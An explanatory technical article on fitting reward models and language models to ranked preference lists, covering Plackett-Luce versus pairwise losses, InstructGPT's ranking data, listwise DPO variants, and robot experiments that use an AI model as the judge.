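A program has to score all k answers to compute the probability of a top-l list, because the answers outside the list also contribute to the denominators. It therefore runs the network k times, whatever the value of l. Combining the scores takes about k + l further steps, which is negligible compared with running the network, since a network with six billion parameters performs roughly 12 billion operations for each word or word fragment it processes.

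List length adds almost nothing to the cost of a training step either. The gradient of the log-probability, which shows how to change the parameters, is

gradient = sum over the k answers of c(i) × (gradient of r(x, y(i)))

c(i) = (1 if the list names i, otherwise 0) − (sum of p(i) over the picks for which i was available)

The program computes the k multipliers c(i), then passes each one back through the network. A longer list changes the multipliers but not the number of passes. The table shows the multipliers for a judge who ranks the answers A, B, C, D when the network's current scores correspond to weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A positive multiplier raises the answer's score.

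| Report | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 choice | 0.60 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Top-2 list | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.53 | −0.27 |
| Full ranking | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Full ranking split into six pairs | 0.96 | 0.22 | −0.40 | −0.78 |

If the judge names only A, training lowers B's score three times as much as D's, because B was the stronger alternative. These errors average out over many judgements, but a second rank corrects B's multiplier immediately.

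Splitting a ranking of k answers into pairs takes no more computation than using the full likelihood, provided the program scores each answer once and reuses the score. If it treats each of the k(k−1)/2 pairs as a separate example, it has to score two answers per pair, so it runs the reward model k(k−1) times instead of k. For nine answers, that is 72 runs instead of 9.

Reusing the scores takes more memory because the program must process all k answers together. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a Plackett-Luce ranking has to fit within one training batch, the group of examples the program processes before each update. Developers may therefore have to split very long rankings.

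### How OpenAI used its rankings

The best-known use of rankings in this field is in training InstructGPT, OpenAI's family of language models trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. For each of the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training data, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Ouyang and colleagues chose this format to collect comparisons faster.

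"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" splits each ranking of k answers into all its pairs. The pairs from all the rankings were at first shuffled into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each answer can be used in up to k−1 separate updates when the pairs are shuffled, so one pass through the pairs resembles several passes through the answers.

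The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element. Each answer then needed only one run of the network, and the reward model predicted preferences much better on data it hadn't seen. In the notation used here, the loss for one ranking is

loss = −(2/(k(k−1))) × sum over pairs of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a score gap of z. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the improvement to how they grouped the pairs, so it isn't evidence that pairs work better than the ranking likelihood. That likelihood keeps the answers together automatically.

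Dividing by the number of pairs, as OpenAI's formula does, gives every ranking the same total weight, although a ranking of nine contains about three times as much information as a ranking of four. A pair from a ranking of nine then counts a sixth as much as one from a ranking of four, compared with half as much under the best multipliers for equally good answers, given earlier. In an equal mixture of the two sizes, OpenAI's formula achieves 75% of the efficiency of the best multipliers, while counting all pairs equally achieves 94%. These figures assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, so they are only a rough guide for a large network.

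Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which also indicates how much information each comparison carried. The information in a comparison equals the probability that two judges disagree, so the average comparison carried about 0.27, compared with 0.5 for equally good answers. This assumes that contractors disagreed because of noise rather than different tastes. The reward models predicted the preferences of contractors in their training data 72% of the time and those of other contractors 70% of the time, so they predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would have.

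### The ranking likelihood compared with pairs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse both ways of fitting a reward model to full rankings. They make three main assumptions:

- The true reward is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and answer.
- The features are known and stay fixed during training.
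- Judges follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly.

This is like freezing a language model and training only its last layer. In InstructGPT, training could change the whole network, so the features changed too.

Under these assumptions, the ranking likelihood and the split into pairs both converge to the true reward. Zhu and colleagues measure the error by averaging over all the pairs of answers in the data. For each pair, they take the squared difference between the estimated and the true reward gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root of this average for the split into pairs is at most

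constant × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² × N))

where γ is a number that becomes small when rewards can differ widely. The bound for the ranking likelihood has an extra factor of k² and a smaller γ, so it is much weaker. Taken literally, it would mean that longer rankings make the likelihood less accurate. Zhu and colleagues say that the bound is probably loose, and Lee and colleagues later proved bounds that improve with k for both methods.

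The large-sample variances give the opposite order. Zhu and colleagues show that the errors of both estimators approach normal distributions, and that the estimator based on the ranking likelihood has the smaller variance. When the answers have equal reward, the efficiencies given earlier for full breaking still apply, so using pairs makes the typical error only about 3% larger for four answers and 7% larger for nine.

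The simulations are consistent with this result. Zhu and colleagues drew three features and the true feature weights from normal distributions, then simulated 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine answers. Both methods' errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The ranking likelihood was more accurate, by a wider margin with nine answers. But the simulated judges followed the model exactly and the features were correct, so the experiment doesn't test how well either method works with real judges or a changing network.

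#### Answers that judges rarely see

Reward estimates can be accurate on average and still be far off for individual answers. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which a system that always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. If judges rarely see an answer, its estimated reward can be far too high, and the system may choose it for that reason.

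Their pessimistic remedy considers every choice of feature weights that fits the data reasonably well, rather than only the best estimate, and selects the behaviour whose worst-case reward is highest. OpenAI's training had a similar safeguard, a penalty that kept the language model close to its original behaviour. Longer lists provide more information about the answers in each set, but no direct evidence about kinds of answers that no set contains.

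### Training the language model directly on lists

After fitting a reward model, a developer usually trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines these two steps by using the language model's own probabilities as the scores.

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the language model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the probability before this training. Suppose the goal is to maximise the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The best model then satisfies

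π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is very hard to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it adds the same constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt, so it cancels at every pick, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) notes. Writing s(y) for β × log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], the loss for a top-l list is

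loss = −sum over picks j = 1 to l of [s(a(j)) − log(sum of exp(s(m)) over the answers m still available)]

With two answers and one pick, this is the original DPO loss. With l = 1 and more than two answers, it is the best-of-k loss, which *STAIF* (2026) uses to train models to follow complex instructions. With l = k−1, it is the full-ranking loss, which search engine researchers already knew as ListMLE, according to *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026).

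For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has given A four times the weight of D. Then π/π_ref must be 4^10 (about a million) times as large for A as for D. Spread evenly over a 200-word answer, this is a change of about 7% in the probability of each word.

The computation again depends on k rather than l, because the program has to run the language model on all k answers at each training step. It also needs their probabilities under the original model, which it can calculate once and store.

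#### Other losses for the same lists

LiPO's loss weights each pair by how much swapping the two answers would change a measure of ranking quality (*Follow the Winners*, 2026). This weight depends on both answers, but Zhao and Xia's condition for estimating utilities consistently from full rankings requires equal weights for all pairs whose winner has the same rank. LiPO may therefore order the top of the list well without correctly estimating the gaps in utility between answers.

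Judges may also sort answers into good and bad groups. The likelihood then sums over the hidden orders within each group. Mult-DPO avoids this sum by minimising a simpler upper bound on the exact loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes TODO, a method that allows for ties, which are common when judges see little difference between answers.

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, derive losses for pairs, best-of-k choices and top-l lists under two models of judges. One is Plackett-Luce. The other is a version of the Mallows model. Its loss for a top-l list is proportional to

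(sum over j = 1 to l−1 of (k−j) × σ(s(a(j+1)) − s(a(j)))) + (sum over unnamed answers m of σ(s(m) − s(a(l))))

This loss compares each named answer with the next one on the list, and the last named answer with all the unnamed ones, which gives k−1 terms for any list length. Each term is bounded because σ never exceeds 1. When a ranking strongly contradicts the current scores, the Plackett-Luce loss grows with the score gap, and its gradient keeps changing the network. The gradient of the Mallows loss fades once the contradiction is large enough, which could help if some of the rankings are mistaken.

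Tang and Feng tested their losses on three language models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The resulting models did better on two standard benchmarks than those trained with competing methods, and top-2 lists generally gave better results than best-of-k choices. The Mallows version performed well with both pairs and longer lists. But benchmark scores reflect the whole training process, so they can't show how much of the gain came from more accurate preference estimates.

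Tang and Feng also describe a common shortcut in academic work. Researchers score several answers with a reward model, then keep only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring as a pair. If the scores contain Plackett-Luce noise, this is the inconsistent best-against-worst split described earlier, so the language model would learn exaggerated differences no matter how many prompts the researchers used.

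### Tests on simulated robots

Experiments on language models often change the format of the data and the loss together. Two robotics studies separate them more clearly.

In the first, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues simulated users who judged the movements of a car on a highway and a spacecraft landing on the moon. The reward was a weighted sum of a few features, such as the vehicle's speed and its distance from the landing pad. Each user answered 25 questions, either choosing the best of three or five movements or ranking them all. They ran each condition eight times and measured how closely the direction of the estimated feature weights matched that of the true weights.

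Full rankings gave clearly better estimates than single choices for both set sizes. A ranking of three movements did as well as choosing the best of five. The information formula for equal utilities predicts a small advantage for the ranking:

| Report | Information | Information per movement shown |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3 choice | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Full ranking of three | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| Best-of-5 choice | 0.80 | 0.16 |
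| Full ranking of five | 2.72 | 0.54 |

The formula is only approximate here because the learner chose its questions and the movements had unequal rewards. The simulated users also never got tired, so the measured benefit of the extra ranks applies to real users only if they can supply those ranks reliably.

Palan and colleagues also tested their system with 15 people and a real robot arm, using one demonstration and 15 preference questions. Generating each question took about 45 seconds, and several participants complained about the wait. When questions take this long to generate, spending a few more seconds ranking the options adds little to the total time.

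#### An AI judge that ranks images

In the second study, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) replaced the human judge with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. The AI judge ranked images of the scene by how close the robot was to completing the task, and a neural network learned a reward from these rankings.

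Katkuri and colleagues compared rankings of three, four and five images with pairwise comparisons. They fitted the rankings both with the Plackett-Luce likelihood and by splitting them into all pairs. After a warm-up period, each training run had 182 rounds of four questions, or 728 queries to the AI judge. RL-VLM-F, an older pairwise method, used 1,456 queries because it needs two per question, one asking the judge to describe the two images and one asking for a preference.

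The table gives the average success rate over five runs with different random seeds. The oracle doesn't depend on the AI judge.

| Data and loss | Queries | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, RL-VLM-F | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of three, Plackett-Luce | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of three, split | 728 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
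| Rankings of four, split | 728 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of five, Plackett-Luce | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of five, split | 728 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Oracle | none | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Katkuri and colleagues compared the two losses for each set size and task. The only difference with a p-value below 0.05 was for rankings of five in the button task, where Plackett-Luce reached 26% and the split 7% (p = 0.045). One such result could easily arise by chance in nine tests, and after correction for multiple testing the p-value was 0.405, so none of the differences was significant.

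The experiment was too small to rule out large differences. Many success rates had standard errors of 15 percentage points or more. If two methods each have a standard error of 15 points and their results are unrelated, they must differ by about 59 points to reach significance with five seeds.

Longer rankings didn't produce a clear gain either. Averaged over the three tasks, the success rate was 55% with pairs and 53% across the six versions with rankings. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that at least one ranking size was competitive in every task, but this compares the best of three sizes with a single pairwise method. By the formula for equal utilities, a ranking of five contains more than five times as much information as a pair, so the lack of improvement suggests that something other than the amount of information limited learning. The AI judge may have made more errors when it had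 more images to rank, or the images may have been too similar or too unrepresentative.

Katkuri and colleagues also cut the number of queries in the drawer task to 182 by asking for one ranking of three images per round. The success rate fell to 49% with Plackett-Luce and 55% with the split, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%. The pairwise methods achieved 89% and 92% with four and eight times as many queries. Neither rate differed significantly from the 49% for Plackett-Luce (p = 0.093 and p = 0.116), but this is weak evidence that a single ranking can replace several pairs. By the equal-utility formula, 182 rankings of three are equivalent to about 425 pairs, fewer than the 728 used in the ordinary pairwise method.

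In a small additional test on the drawer task, with one ranking of three images per round, random images led to a success rate of 27%. More varied images, taken from different stages of the task, raised it to 93%. In the door task, with varied images, increasing the number of rankings per round from one to five raised the success rate from 25% to 62%. These tests had only three runs per condition, but they suggest that the choice of images can matter more than the choice of loss.

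### What changes when an AI model is the judge

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan et al., 2025) divides the sources of rewards into people and AI models, which can supply preferences for training much as people do. A person needs time to read the answers and additional time to order them. The computation an AI judge needs depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes, and naming another rank adds only a few words.

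Suppose the prompt and instructions take up 200 tokens (words or word fragments) and each answer takes up 500. The next table uses these invented lengths, ignores the judge's short reply, and assumes equal utilities and equal reliability at every set size.

| Report | Tokens read | Information | Information per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 1,200 | 0.50 | 4.2 |
| Full ranking of four | 2,200 | 1.92 | 8.7 |
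| Best-of-9 choice | 4,700 | 0.89 | 1.9 |
| Top-3 list of nine | 4,700 | 2.62 | 5.6 |
| Full ranking of nine | 4,700 | 6.17 | 13.1 |

Asking for only the best of a large set wastes most of the reading, as it does with human judges. A full ranking of nine gives about three times as much information per token as pairs. Comparing all 36 pairs separately would require 43,200 tokens, nine times as many as the ranking. The advantage shrinks if the judge writes a long analysis of every comparison before deciding, because the writing could take more compute than the reading.

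An AI judge doesn't get tired from one query to the next, but it may become less accurate as the set of images grows. Katkuri and colleagues give two reasons. A larger set is more likely to contain images that are hard to tell apart, and the judge has to consider more material at once. No set size was consistently best in their results.

Suppose that ranking nine answers together makes the judge respond to only a fraction of each utility gap, as in the earlier model of inattention. According to the information formula, ranking is still more efficient than comparing pairs when the gaps are small, as long as that fraction is above about 56%. A researcher could check whether it is by asking the judge to compare some of the same answers in pairs.

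The instructions can also affect the quality of the lower ranks. Katkuri and colleagues told the judge to return a complete ranking even if the differences were subtle, so it had to guess when it couldn't distinguish the images. RL-VLM-F let the judge mark a pair as uncertain and discarded those pairs. A ranking could similarly allow ties or stop early, although the analyst would have to consider why some lists are shorter.

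More rankings won't remove errors that the judge makes consistently. If an AI judge favours long answers regardless of quality, the reward model learns that bias more precisely with each additional rank. Repeating a query helps only with errors that vary from one reply to the next.

#### Preferences that are almost certain

A consistent judge also creates a problem for the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models. If A and C each beat B 99% of the time, the models predict that A beats C 50% of the time. If A instead beats B 99.9% of the time, its odds against B rise from 99 to 999, and the predicted chance that A beats C rises to 91%. An error of less than one percentage point in one comparison can therefore greatly change the prediction for another.

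Katkuri and colleagues cite Xu and Kankanhalli, who show that Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models both have this weakness, but prove that Plackett-Luce models of longer rankings are less sensitive than Bradley-Terry models. The proof is about how a model's probabilities depend on each other, so it doesn't show that training a reward model on longer rankings will make it more accurate.

Longer rankings have a more direct advantage in this example. A judge who ranks A, B and C together almost always puts B last, so nearly every ranking compares A with C. Pairs that include B give very little information about that comparison. The researcher could get the same benefit by asking judges to compare only A and C, but would first have to know that this was the pair in doubt.

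*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* treats the set of answers as fixed and allows for uncertainty about how the judge should have ranked them. Most earlier robust methods for preference training instead allowed for errors in the distribution of prompts, pairs or judges.

### Ranking comparisons by their strength

If a judge would almost always choose the same item, repeating the comparison reveals little about how strong the preference is. Kaufmann and colleagues use other data as evidence of its strength, such as how long the judge took to choose. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, so a quick choice suggests a large gap between the items' utilities.

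Their method applies Plackett-Luce to comparisons instead of answers. It first groups the comparisons so that response times are roughly comparable, for example by putting each judge's comparisons in a separate group. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest. The score of a comparison is the difference between the utilities of the winner and the loser:

score of a comparison = u(winner) − u(loser)

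The method then adds an imaginary comparison with a score of zero at the bottom of the ranking. This encourages every real comparison to have a positive score, meaning that its winner has the higher utility. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match the accuracy Bradley-Terry reached with the full dataset. Shuffling the response times removed the benefit, so the gain came from the information in the times rather than from the new loss. Kaufmann and colleagues note that smaller rankings sometimes work better when measures of preference strength are noisy. Unlike a longer list of answers, these rankings require no extra work from the judge, but they depend on response time or another measure reliably indicating the strength of each preference.
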